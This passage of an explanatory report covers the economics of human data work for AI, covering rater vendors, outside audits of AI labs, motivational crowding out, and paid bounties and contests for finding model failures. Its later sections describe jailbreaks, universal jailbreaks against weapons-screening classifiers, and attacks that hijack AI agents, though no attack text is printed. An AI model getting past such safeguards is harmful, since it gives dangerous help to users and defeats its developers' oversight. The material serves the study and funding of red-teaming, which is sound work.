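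The software, Insightful, also missed some of the cheating it was supposed to catch. The retail expert turned it off before asking chatbots to help with her prompts. The vendor could have seen that her recorded hours were low, but it wanted low hours.

Vendors also make it difficult for workers to report problems. Most workers don't know which developer they are working for, and their contracts forbid them to discuss the details of the work. Raters who notice that the guidelines reward wrong answers can tell only their team lead, who has a deadline to meet. The auditors in Gujarat at least sent their reports directly to the regulator.

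When Mercor closed its video-tagging project for Meta and offered the same work at lower pay, it removed the help and support channels and stopped workers from messaging one another. Workers could find no team leads to answer questions. Futurism's *Short Changed*, citing Business Insider, reports that Mercor justified the lower rate with steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. One worker suspected that Mercor was testing how little it could pay without harming the data. A Mercor spokesperson said that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

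Some projects pass one team's mistakes to the next. Mercor has groups of professionals invent a company and write a hundred or more documents for it, sometimes over several 16-hour days. Another team then uses the documents to set tasks that a model can't do. If the tired first team gives two different figures for the same budget, the model may fail because of the contradiction. The second team is looking for failures, so it has little reason to check whether an error in the documents caused one.

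These accounts document copied work, confusing instructions and pressure to hurry, but they don't measure how many labels were wrong as a result. Only the developer and the vendor have the data to find out, and the vendor could lose business if it published the answer.

### Applying the Gujarat changes to AI data

A developer could hire reviewers itself, or buy reviews from a company that doesn't supply the labels. The developer would assign batches to reviewers at random and pay them the same whether they accepted or rejected an item. The developer's own experts would repeat a random sample of reviews, and reviewers would earn a bonus for accuracy. The fee would have to be high enough to cover careful reading, as the fee in Gujarat covered real measurements.

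The main obstacle to basing reviewers' pay on repeat reviews is that two careful reviewers can disagree. Repeat reviews would work well for factual errors, copied text and ignored instructions, but the developer should pay reviewers a flat fee for judging matters of taste.

A developer has good reason to pay for these checks, because bad training data make its own product worse. A Gujarat factory, by contrast, had no use for an accurate report of its own pollution. With training data, the conflict of interest lies mostly with the vendor, and a developer removes much of it by choosing and paying the reviewers itself.

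### Outside auditors for AI companies

A developer's interests change when someone evaluates the safety of a finished product. If a red-teamer gets the model to give dangerous advice about ibuprofen during training, the developer can fix the problem. A week before release, the same discovery could delay the launch. The developer may still want to know, since a public failure would drive away customers, but it has a reason to prefer a less thorough evaluator.

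Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December, they agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. The companies must choose their auditors before the control standards are due, because the dates for those standards and for board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

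The accord covers only six clients, so an auditor that loses one may lose a large part of this business. Having few auditors could help, because each would have a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated audit markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

The government or another independent body could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them to the six companies and pay them from a fund that all six contribute to. Assigning a new auditor every year might waste effort, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company builds and tests its models. For a similar reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits.

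An AI audit would be easier to repeat than a pollution measurement in one respect, because a second team can run the same tests on a saved copy of the model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. The team should also test the version the public uses without warning the company, which could otherwise give its auditor a more cautious model than the one it sells. Gujarat's factories knew when their auditors were coming and could turn on their filters for the day.

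Accurate reports may still change little if a company faces no consequences for what they show. In Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution were mostly those that risked being shut down. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the AI accord is nonbinding, and Faisal reports that a company faces no penalty for missing the December deadline. An auditor free to publish its findings could put some pressure on a company through its customers and investors, but a company that chooses its own auditor can pick one that agrees to keep the findings private.

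## Whether payment weakens the wish to contribute

Bonuses, checks and penalties make careful work pay better than careless work, but some people would help an AI developer without them. A user might report a chatbot's dangerous answer because she worries it will hurt someone, and paying her could weaken that concern.

Let $C$ be the amount people contribute, $p$ the payment and $m(p)$ their motivation, meaning their own wish to contribute, which may depend on the payment. A small rise in pay then changes contributions by

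$$\frac{dC}{dp} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial m} \times \frac{dm}{dp}$$

The first term is the direct effect of payment, which is normally positive. The second is how strongly contributions depend on motivation, multiplied by how much payment changes motivation. Payment crowds out motivation if $dm/dp$ is negative and crowds it in if it is positive. Total contributions fall only if the loss through motivation is larger than the direct gain.

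Suppose users send a developer 100 reports a month without pay. Each dollar offered per report brings in another 20 reports a month, but any payment reduces the number motivated by concern from 100 to 60.

| Payment per report | Monthly reports while the payment runs | Monthly reports afterwards, if concern doesn't recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| $1 | 80 | 60 |
| $2 | 100 | 60 |
| $5 | 160 | 60 |

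Paying $1 immediately reduces the number of reports the developer gets, while paying $5 increases it, and the developer won't notice any crowding out until it stops paying. Six months at $5 would bring in 360 extra reports, but the developer would lose the same number over the nine months after payments ended.

These counts leave out quality. If 90% of the unpaid reports describe a real problem but only half of those paid for at $5 each do, the developer gets 90 useful reports a month for free and 80 for $800. Crowding out can therefore mean that people contribute less while they are paid, contribute less afterwards, or make worse contributions. Evidence for one of these effects isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

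### Blood, puzzles and late parents

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would discourage people from giving it. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, report little evidence for this. They cite a systematic review that found no sign that payments discourage blood donation while they are on offer. Too few studies had followed donors to show what happens after the payments end.

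Psychologists began to test the idea in the early 1970s. Edward Deci rewarded some students for activities such as solving puzzles. Once the rewards stopped, those students did less of the activities than students who had never been rewarded. Mark Lepper and colleagues studied nursery-school children who had shown the most interest in a new drawing activity. They promised some children a reward for drawing, gave others a surprise reward and gave the rest nothing. Later, the children who had expected a reward spent less of their free time drawing than the others. Santy and colleagues point out that these children's drawings were also slightly worse.

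Researchers have since run more than a hundred similar experiments, mostly with children and college students doing simple tasks. Two large meta-analyses disagree about how common the effect is, largely because they included different studies. But both found that praise and surprise rewards don't weaken motivation. Rewards for boring tasks also do no harm, and may help a little. A developer can't make much use of surprise rewards, though, because someone who gets one may expect another.

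Psychologists usually measure what people do after a reward ends, while economists look for a fall in contributions while people are being paid. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents who collected their children late. According to *Markets and the crowding out of conservation‐relevant behavior* (Cinner, Barnes and colleagues, 2020), late pickups nearly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had felt guilty about being late, but seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini found that students collecting for charity raised less money when paid a small commission than when paid nothing.

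Promberger and Marteau compared studies that found payment weakened motivation with studies of payments for losing weight, giving up smoking and other healthy behaviour, which mostly found no such effect. They concluded that rewards do harm when people already do a simple activity a lot because they enjoy it. They also concluded that rewards do harm when the activity is more complex and the two sides' interests conflict, as an employer's and a worker's do. Rating fits the second situation, since the developer wants care and the rater may want to finish. But few people would compare 300 pairs of answers for pleasure, so most raters have little enjoyment to lose, and less than someone who reports dangerous answers unpaid.

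### Why money might weaken motivation

According to self-determination theory, which grew out of Deci's work, people stay motivated when they feel free to choose what they do, competent at it and connected to others. Payment would then weaken motivation mainly when it makes people feel controlled. A flat fee that leaves a red-teamer free to choose her targets should weaken her motivation less than the same amount paid through software that logs her pauses.

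Payment can also change what an activity means, as the fine seems to have done for the parents. People partly infer their own motives from their behaviour, so someone who has been paid for 50 reports may conclude that she does it for the money, and other people may conclude the same about her. Reporting dangerous answers for free makes a person look public-spirited. If she is paid, others can't tell whether she cares, so she loses that reason to report.

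People also draw conclusions about whoever offers the money. If a vendor introduces hidden gold questions and a bonus for passing them, a conscientious rater may decide that the vendor expects her to cheat. People can also draw encouraging conclusions. Cinner and colleagues describe a study in Nepal in which paying for conservation patrols strengthened people's belief that others approved of patrolling, which increased their motivation.

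A developer needs to know which of these causes applies, because the remedies differ. If people resent being controlled, the developer can keep paying them and give them more freedom. That won't help if the payment itself has led them to see the work as a job rather than a favour.

### After the conservation payments end

Conservation programmes often pay for a few years and then stop, so researchers can see what landowners do next. The Ugandan programme described earlier, which roughly halved tree loss in the villages where a charity offered payments, ended in 2013. Six years later, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues interviewed 753 landowners from those villages and from the villages that had received no offer (*Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, 2023).

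Each landowner chose one of six packages of 20 seedlings, each a different mix of native trees and eucalyptus. Eucalyptus grows faster and brings in money sooner, but it uses more water and exhausts the soil. One randomly picked landowner in each village received the package they had chosen, so people had a reason to choose what they really wanted. In the villages where the charity had offered payments, native trees made up 60.6% of the seedlings chosen on average, compared with 57.5% in the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also gave almost identical answers to questions about why they would plant native trees.

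The study could reliably detect a gap of nine percentage points. But only about 35% of the landowners interviewed in the paid villages had joined the programme. If the payments affected nobody else, the choices of those who joined would have had to shift by about 26 points to be reliably detected. They had also received only $113 each on average over the two years, and a smaller loss of motivation could have faded by 2019. The trial makes large and lasting damage across whole villages unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate effect on those who were paid.

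Landowners' behaviour after the payments ended is also reassuring. A separate satellite study found that the Ugandan villages didn't cancel out their gains by clearing forest faster once the programme was over. *Lasting environmental protection through monetary incentives* (2023), a summary from the University of Innsbruck, reports that landowners in Colombia studied by the economist Esther Blanco went on protecting their land after their payments stopped.

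However, people can keep conserving land after payments end for reasons other than a wish to conserve it. Pagiola, Honey-Rosés and Freire-González (2016) found in *Evaluation of the Permanence of Land Use Change* that changes in land use on farms in Quindío, Colombia, had largely lasted four years after the last payment. A programme had paid the farmers to make improvements such as planting trees in their pastures. Once the trees had grown, even a farmer who cared only about profit might have kept them.

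Most of the other experimental evidence comes from games that researchers run with farmers and other people who live off natural resources. Players earn real money depending on how much they choose to conserve. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) is a meta-analysis of such experiments, covering 2,894 people and 44,540 decisions. Payments increased conservation while they lasted. After the payments ended, people on average conserved no less than they would have if they had never been paid.

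The meta-analysis itself raises doubts about how well these games measure crowding out and whether the results apply elsewhere. Each person made only about 15 decisions. In *Temporary PES do not crowd out*, for example, 676 Colombian farmers received payments that ended within a single session. A farmer may not come to think of conservation as a job that quickly, and even if she did, her choices in the next few rounds might not show it. The averages could also hide differences between people. Payments had the most effect on those who had conserved least at the start, according to Monash University's summary of the study, *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?* These people had the least motivation to lose, and their gains may have offset losses among the most committed.

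*Motivational Crowding in Payments for Ecosystem Service Schemes* (Yasué and Akers, 2019) examines the design of 74 real schemes. Signs of weaker motivation were more common in schemes that took away people's sense of control, while signs of stronger motivation were more common in those that gave local people power and provided non-cash benefits to the community. This fits self-determination theory, but it is only a correlation, and villages that already work well together may be better at winning control over a scheme. Motivation was also related to how well the schemes did socially but not to how well they protected nature, perhaps because a controlling scheme can protect a forest through inspections even if people come to resent it.

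Some evidence suggests that payments change attitudes. Cinner and colleagues cite research in Cambodia, where people in a payment scheme came to value the forest mainly for money, having previously valued it mainly for food, shelter and health. In Australia, fewer people took part in voluntary schemes for conserving rural land as paid ones spread. Neither finding shows that nature ended up worse off. People who value a forest for its payments may protect it just as well while the payments continue, and some of the Australian volunteers may have moved to paid schemes.

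Snilsveit, Stevenson and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector*, reviewed 18 programmes and could not tell whether money had undermined people's existing wish to protect nature. In studies of three large programmes, a substantial share of participants said they would go back to their old practices without the payments. That would be a reason to keep paying, but it isn't crowding out, because a farmer who goes back to ploughing a hillside as she did before the programme has lost no motivation. Crowding out would mean that she treated the land worse than she did before anyone paid her.

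### Whether pay spoils AI data

Santy and colleagues argue that reliance on pay is making data from people worse. They think the best data come from people behaving naturally, such as a reader who corrects a Wikipedia article because the mistake annoys her. At first, workers on paid platforms want money but also have some interest in the tasks. When that interest fades, the platform pays more and controls workers more tightly, which weakens their interest further. Eventually they look for the quickest way to finish, which today is often to use a chatbot. Santy and colleagues would still use small payments to get people started, but they would rather design tasks people want to do, such as games.

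Santy and colleagues' main example contrasts sites like Wikipedia with paid platforms like Mechanical Turk, which differ in more than pay. A Wikipedia editor chooses her subject, sees her changes online at once and can discuss them with other editors. A Mechanical Turk worker does a small piece of a stranger's project and may never learn what happened to it. Santy and colleagues argue that splitting work into small pieces weakens motivation, so the splitting could explain the contrast even if pay did no harm. Readers also see Wikipedia after other editors have removed many of the bad changes, while a developer receives the bad labels along with the good ones.

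Widespread chatbot use among raters doesn't show that pay weakened their wish to contribute, because pay may instead have attracted people who never had that wish. Such people should copy from their first day, and a vendor could reduce copying by choosing better applicants. If pay did weaken the wish, raters who began carefully should get worse over the months. Boredom would have the same effect, so to find the cause a vendor would have to vary the pay or the controls at random and follow the same raters over time.

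The classic experiments are also a poor match for most rating work. They found the clearest harm in activities that people already enjoyed, and they measured it after the reward had ended. When a rater's pay ends, she stops rating and the developer gets no more labels from her, however she feels about the work. People can also be paid for work and still be interested in it. *More than fun and money* surveyed 431 Mechanical Turk workers, many of whom gave more weight to enjoyment, including freedom and variety in their tasks, than to money. People may exaggerate such motives in a survey, but the answers don't suggest that payment had removed all their interest in the work.

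Ho and colleagues' proofreaders and the annotators studied by Laux and colleagues did slightly better with an accuracy bonus, which suggests that pay doesn't generally make work worse. However, both groups were already working for pay, so these experiments can't show how people who had been helping for free respond when they are first paid.

*Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared volunteers and paid workers on the same difficult task, which makes it a fairer comparison than the one with Wikipedia. Paid workers could perform about as well as the volunteers, and the way they were paid affected whether they worked faster or more accurately. The two groups probably differed in more than pay, since the volunteers had chosen to help with science and the paid workers had come to earn money. But if payment badly harmed this kind of work, the paid workers should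 have done much worse.

### Telling workers what their labels are for

A developer can also try to raise motivation directly by explaining what the work is for. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested this on 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Everyone did the same job, clicking on the centres of 90 cells in an image. The first image paid 10 cents, the next paid 9 and so on down to 2, and workers could stop at any time.

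Some workers were told that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and were thanked for it. A second group was told only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group was told the same thing as the second, and also that nobody would keep their work.

| | Cancer research | No purpose given | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
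| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked very precisely | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Workers who were told a purpose labeled more images than workers who were told none, but their labels were not significantly more precise. Workers who expected their labels to be thrown away labeled about as many images as the group told no purpose, but their precision was about seven percentage points lower after Chandler and Kapelner adjusted for differences between countries. Lost meaning may not be the only cause, because these workers could also expect that nobody would catch their mistakes.

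The extra labels in the cancer group may have been less useful than the first ones. Across the experiment, labels from people who had done more than ten images were 14 points less precise. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that those who kept going longest were working too fast. A sense of purpose could make this worse if it keeps tired people working.

Because all three groups received the same rates, the experiment shows how motivation affects contributions ($\partial C/\partial m$ in the formula) but not how pay affects motivation. A 2011 experiment by Jakob Rogstadius and colleagues comes closer by varying both the pay and the stated purpose of the work for Mechanical Turk workers who examined medical images. Describing the work as helping others improved its quality, but raising pay did not. Pay and purpose also seemed to strengthen each other, which is the opposite of crowding out.

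Other experiments suggest that messages about purpose can have unexpected effects. In *Research as Leisure*, researchers told some unpaid volunteers on a large science website more about the value of their contribution. Fewer took part, but those who did produced better work, perhaps because the information helped people decide whether the task suited them. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, an employer hired more than 1,500 people and told some of them about its good works. This led 24% more workers to neglect their main duties. The study suggests that people who feel they have done good by working for such a firm then allow themselves to behave worse. A developer that introduces such a message should therefore check the labels afterwards, because keener workers may not be more careful.

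Marking cells for a few cents is very different from a lawyer's work judging legal answers for $400 an hour. The lawyer may enjoy the problems and care about the law, so she has more interest to lose. But she is also used to being paid for her judgment, and few people think a salary stops doctors from caring about their patients. The purpose of the work could even discourage her if she believes she is training her replacement. Any estimate of the effect on experts like her is therefore a guess based on studies of much simpler work.

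Raters who don't know which developer they work for are in a similar position to the workers who marked "objects of interest". A developer could tell a random half of its experts how their last batch had changed the model, then have other experts check everyone's next batch. This test would cost little and show whether knowing the purpose makes experts more careful or only more willing to continue.

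### Motivation as a reason to pay less

If a sense of purpose makes people willing to work, an employer might offer purpose in place of money. Chandler and Kapelner studied whether employers could use meaning to get more and better work at a lower wage. Workers who thought they were helping cancer research earned slightly less per hour, though the difference was not statistically significant. They earned less partly because they labelled more images, and each image paid less than the last. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) found that online workers would accept lower pay after reading about an employer's social responsibility.

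People accept less money for work they like, and that isn't necessarily unfair. In research cited by Chandler and Kapelner, new PhDs wanted higher wages to take industry jobs that gave them less freedom to do their own research. A scientist who takes the lower salary gets that freedom in return, but a rater who accepts less for a good cause has only the employer's word that the cause exists. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, the cancer images were ten doctored lookalikes, and the researchers used the workers' clicks to measure their accuracy, not to find tumours. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a company that did the same to lower its wage bill would be cheating its workers.

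Many raters also need the money too much to treat it as secondary. A survey cited by Chandler and Kapelner found that Mechanical Turk was the main source of income for 27% of its Indian workers and 14% of its American ones. If a developer cuts pay from $15 an hour to $12 and appeals to a worthy cause instead, people who need the $15 will leave. Its labels will then come from people who can afford to work for less, and their opinions may differ from everyone else's.

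The evidence for crowding out doesn't support low wages. Its clearest examples involve adding money to something people already did for free, and very small payments seem to do the most harm. Someone who already works for pay may take a cut as an insult and lose more motivation. A developer that doesn't want to offend people who report failures out of concern can offer a proper fee and let them refuse it or give it to charity.

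## Bounties and prizes for finding failures

Setting a fair fee for finding a failure is harder than setting one for a label. A rater finishes a label every few minutes, but a red-teamer may search for a month and find nothing, and the developer can't easily tell whether she was lazy or the model was sound. The developer also needs rules for what counts as a failure, how to grade its severity and how to handle payment when two people report the same one.

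OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. The programme, described in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), rewards reports of several kinds of failure, including attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, a model that can browse or act on the user's behalf. To qualify, such an attack must work at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show "plausible and material harm". The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI won't pay, for instance, for getting the model to use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine.

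Requiring an attack to work at least 50% of the time excludes flukes, but also some failures that matter. An attack that works once in 20 tries would succeed against 50,000 people if a criminal aimed it at a million. A reporter can also get a weaker attack accepted by repeating the test and submitting the best run, since an attack that works 40% of the time will succeed in at least five of ten tries in 37% of tests. The developer should therefore fix the number of tries beforehand and run them itself.

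### Paying for time, for failures or for being first

Suppose 20 red-teamers can each spend 50 hours on a model, and each values her time at $60 an hour. The model has an easy failure that all of them will find on the first morning. It also has a serious one that each has a 5% chance of finding if she searches for the full 50 hours. If all 20 do, the chance that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

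Paying red-teamers by the hour costs the developer $60,000. The developer can tell them where to look and ask for notes on what didn't work, but someone who stops searching after the first morning earns as much as someone who keeps going. If the developer instead pays $1,000 for every accepted failure, it will spend $20,000 on 20 reports of the same easy failure. Looking for the serious failure would add only $50 to each person's expected earnings, so hardly anyone would do it.

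With a first-finder bounty, the developer pays only the first person to find the serious failure. Each red-teamer then has a 3.2% chance of winning, so the bounty has to be about $94,000 to make her 50 hours worth $3,000. The developer pays it only 64% of the time, so its average cost is again $60,000. The bounty moves the risk to the red-teamers, at least 19 of whom will earn nothing, without making the search cheaper. Real bounties for AI failures are mostly well below $94,000, so they presumably attract people who think they are better than the rest, enjoy the search or would work for less.

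A first-finder rule also makes people report quickly, which gives the developer more time to fix the problem. But it discourages duplicate reports, which show how easy a failure is to find. If 12 of 20 people find a failure, criminals probably will too. A small fee for duplicates would encourage people to report them, though friends could then share a discovery and each claim the fee. Some people also try to be first by reporting before they have done the work. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other firms, now penalises users who automatically submit common types of finding as soon as a programme opens, without showing that the findings cause any harm.

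Anthropic paid its early red-teamers per completed conversation or by the hour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports that most of the 324 red-teamers in 2022 came from Mechanical Turk, where they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, or under $2 per conversation. A few people hired through another site earned $20 an hour. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects the habits of a small group.

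Anthropic also saw the effect of the two kinds of pay in its ordinary comparison data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two groups of regular workers of about the same size, one on Mechanical Turk and one mostly paid by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons. They chose to do more work, and per-task pay gave them a reason to keep conversations short.

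### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

By 2025 Anthropic was paying for much rarer failures. It had built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

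According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 800 people applied to the first bounty and Anthropic invited 405, of whom about 183 took part. The reward was up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten questions, but nobody found one in two months.

Anthropic could not observe how much effort people had made, so it paid them $50 for each response to a survey about their hours. It told them that the payment didn't depend on the number they gave, which removed the reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic spent almost $3,000 on the survey, so it had fewer than 60 responses from which to estimate everyone's total hours. It estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

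Anthropic then opened a public demonstration for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about both tests, reports that 339 people spent around 3,700 hours on the demonstration. On the third day, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four entrants succeeded in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that was borderline universal.

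Under the announced rule, two of the four would have received nothing, but Anthropic paid them too and spent $55,000 in total. That is about $15 per hour of work across all participants, 335 of whom received no prize. The money may have led to the late successes, but the participants had also had five days to learn how the system behaved. Without a second group that was offered no prize, the two explanations can't be separated.

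Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 in an invitation-only round on classifiers it had not yet released, according to Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It has since replaced that system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the newer classifiers over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk flaw but no universal jailbreak.

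Counting attempts requires deciding who was really red-teaming, because a bounty that provides access to a strong model can attract people with no interest in finding failures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore counts only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This excludes people who were using the model for ordinary work, but it could also exclude a skilled red-teamer whose attempts seldom triggered the classifiers.

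### What silence is worth

When nobody wins a bounty, it means that no participant reported the specified failure. The strength of this as evidence of safety depends on how many people took part, how long they worked and how much money they were offered. If each of the 183 people in Anthropic's first bounty had a 1.6% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, about one such bounty in 20 would still end without a winner. The result therefore can't rule out a 1.6% chance per person, which would mean about 16 successes among 1,000 equally able attackers.

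In the public demonstration, one entrant in 339 found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183 would find none roughly 58% of the time. The first bounty could therefore easily have found none even if its system was no stronger than the one people broke in February, although the questions and conditions differed. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody could get through.

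Bounty participants can also face easier conditions than a criminal would, in which case a successful break doesn't show that a criminal would have succeeded. In the demonstration, participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could normally investigate suspicious users and repair weaknesses.

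The size of a bounty matters because people who find a failure can decline to sell it. OpenAI's biology bounties have offered $25,000 for one prompt that gets a model to answer every question in a set. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used ten questions and added $10,000 for the first team to get them all answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the set to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. If no one claims the higher reward either, it becomes less likely that people are holding back prompts because the reward is too low.

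Accepted researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement, however, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone has won the bounty. Secrecy is reasonable for a method of getting help with biological weapons, but OpenAI could still publish the number of participants, the hours they worked and the number of successful reports without describing the methods.

### Public competitions

Competitions pay for many failures at once. In 2024, Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $40,000 in its first competition, and 631 people made 100,000 attacks on 25 models. In March and April 2025, it ran a larger competition on AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them got an agent to break its rules. The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack.

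The rules of that contest, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, dealt with several of the problems in this report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute funded the prizes, but experts from the British and American government institutes did the judging. Contestants did not know which models they were attacking, and new targets arrived every week. Gray Swan reports that 161 people won prizes, and not only for the largest number of breaks. Some prizes rewarded the first person to cause a particular failure in a particular model, which limits the gain from repeating one trick. Others went to newcomers and to people who found a model refusing harmless requests.

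A later contest shows why a simple count of successes is a poor basis for prizes. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Someone paid for each successful attack would earn the most by concentrating on the weakest model, where each discovery is least useful to others. A buyer could pay more for breaking a model that has resisted most attempts.

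Every model failed, so the contest could compare the models but could not certify any of them as safe. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always harder to break. Prize money has kept growing, and in October 2026 Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge.

### When a report costs ten cents

Automatic grading makes these contests affordable. In Anthropic's demonstration, people had more than 300,000 chats, and a model did the grading. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions. Most bounties can't be graded this way, because the buyer doesn't know in advance what kind of failure people will report. Someone has to read each report, and people can now use AI to write reports with almost no effort.

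Suppose a machine-written report costs $0.10 and has a one in 1,000 chance of winning $500. The sender's average profit is

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \$500 - \$0.10 = \$0.40$$

Sending 1,000 reports costs $100 and earns $500 if one of them finds a real flaw. Reviewing them costs the project much more. At curl, a free data transfer program that runs on an estimated thirty billion devices and services, each report typically took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, according to CoClaw. At $60 an hour, a review by three people for 30 minutes costs $90. A project that reviewed all 1,000 reports would therefore spend at least $90,000 to find one flaw, plus the $500 bounty.

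curl's bounty began in 2019 and worked well for years. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or weaknesses an attacker could use, and over 15% of reports turned out to be real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, blamed invented AI reports and people who exaggerated whatever they found. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

LWN reports that he had tried other remedies first. A form asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could return the next day under a new name. Public shaming helped a little.

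Two weeks after the payments stopped, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* told other developers that fewer reports were arriving but some were still invented. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that by April the invented reports had practically disappeared and about 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities again, while reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate.

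Money may not have caused the junk reports, because curl had also changed the site where it took reports and then changed back, and AI tools had improved in the meantime. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. When someone asked what he had done differently, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Before the closure, reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties had stayed mostly flat, so a reward alone doesn't cause a surge in reports.

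Reading reports remained a burden after the bounty ended. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, most of them long and detailed, and in July its developers refused all vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. That is nearly as many in eleven months, ten of them without rewards, as the bounty had paid for in almost seven years. Now that AI makes flaws so easy to find, a bounty like curl's would probably pay for many reports that people would have submitted anyway, which is the additionality problem again.

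### Deposits, reputations and proof

A deposit makes the sender share the cost of a bad report. In the example above, losing 40 cents on each rejected report would wipe out the sender's profit. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen proposes about $100, which would also cover the shortest of curl's reviews. But honest people could lose money too. At $500 a flaw, someone whose reports are right 15% of the time, once the average for curl, would win an average of $75 per report and lose $85 in deposits. Cohen would therefore return the deposit for any sincere attempt. He admits that swindlers could set up fake bounties to collect deposits. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and refunds take work to handle and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

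Reputation rules limit how often an unknown person can try. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects including curl's, allows people without a good record up to four initial reports. Four of the machine-written reports above would earn $1.60 on average, so flooding would pay only for someone with very many accounts. GitHub also cut its public rewards to between $250 and $10,000 and created a group of proven researchers who earn $1,000 to more than $30,000. Researchers can join with one critical finding or seven minor ones. Members have more to lose by sending junk, much as raters who expect months of work have more to lose by skimming.

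Such rules can shut out newcomers altogether. Node.js, a widely used programming tool, first required a minimum reputation score for vulnerability reports. Since February, new researchers without a score have had to contact the team through a chat group instead (Node.js, *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). A patient researcher can get past that barrier, but someone who has stumbled on one serious problem may not bother.

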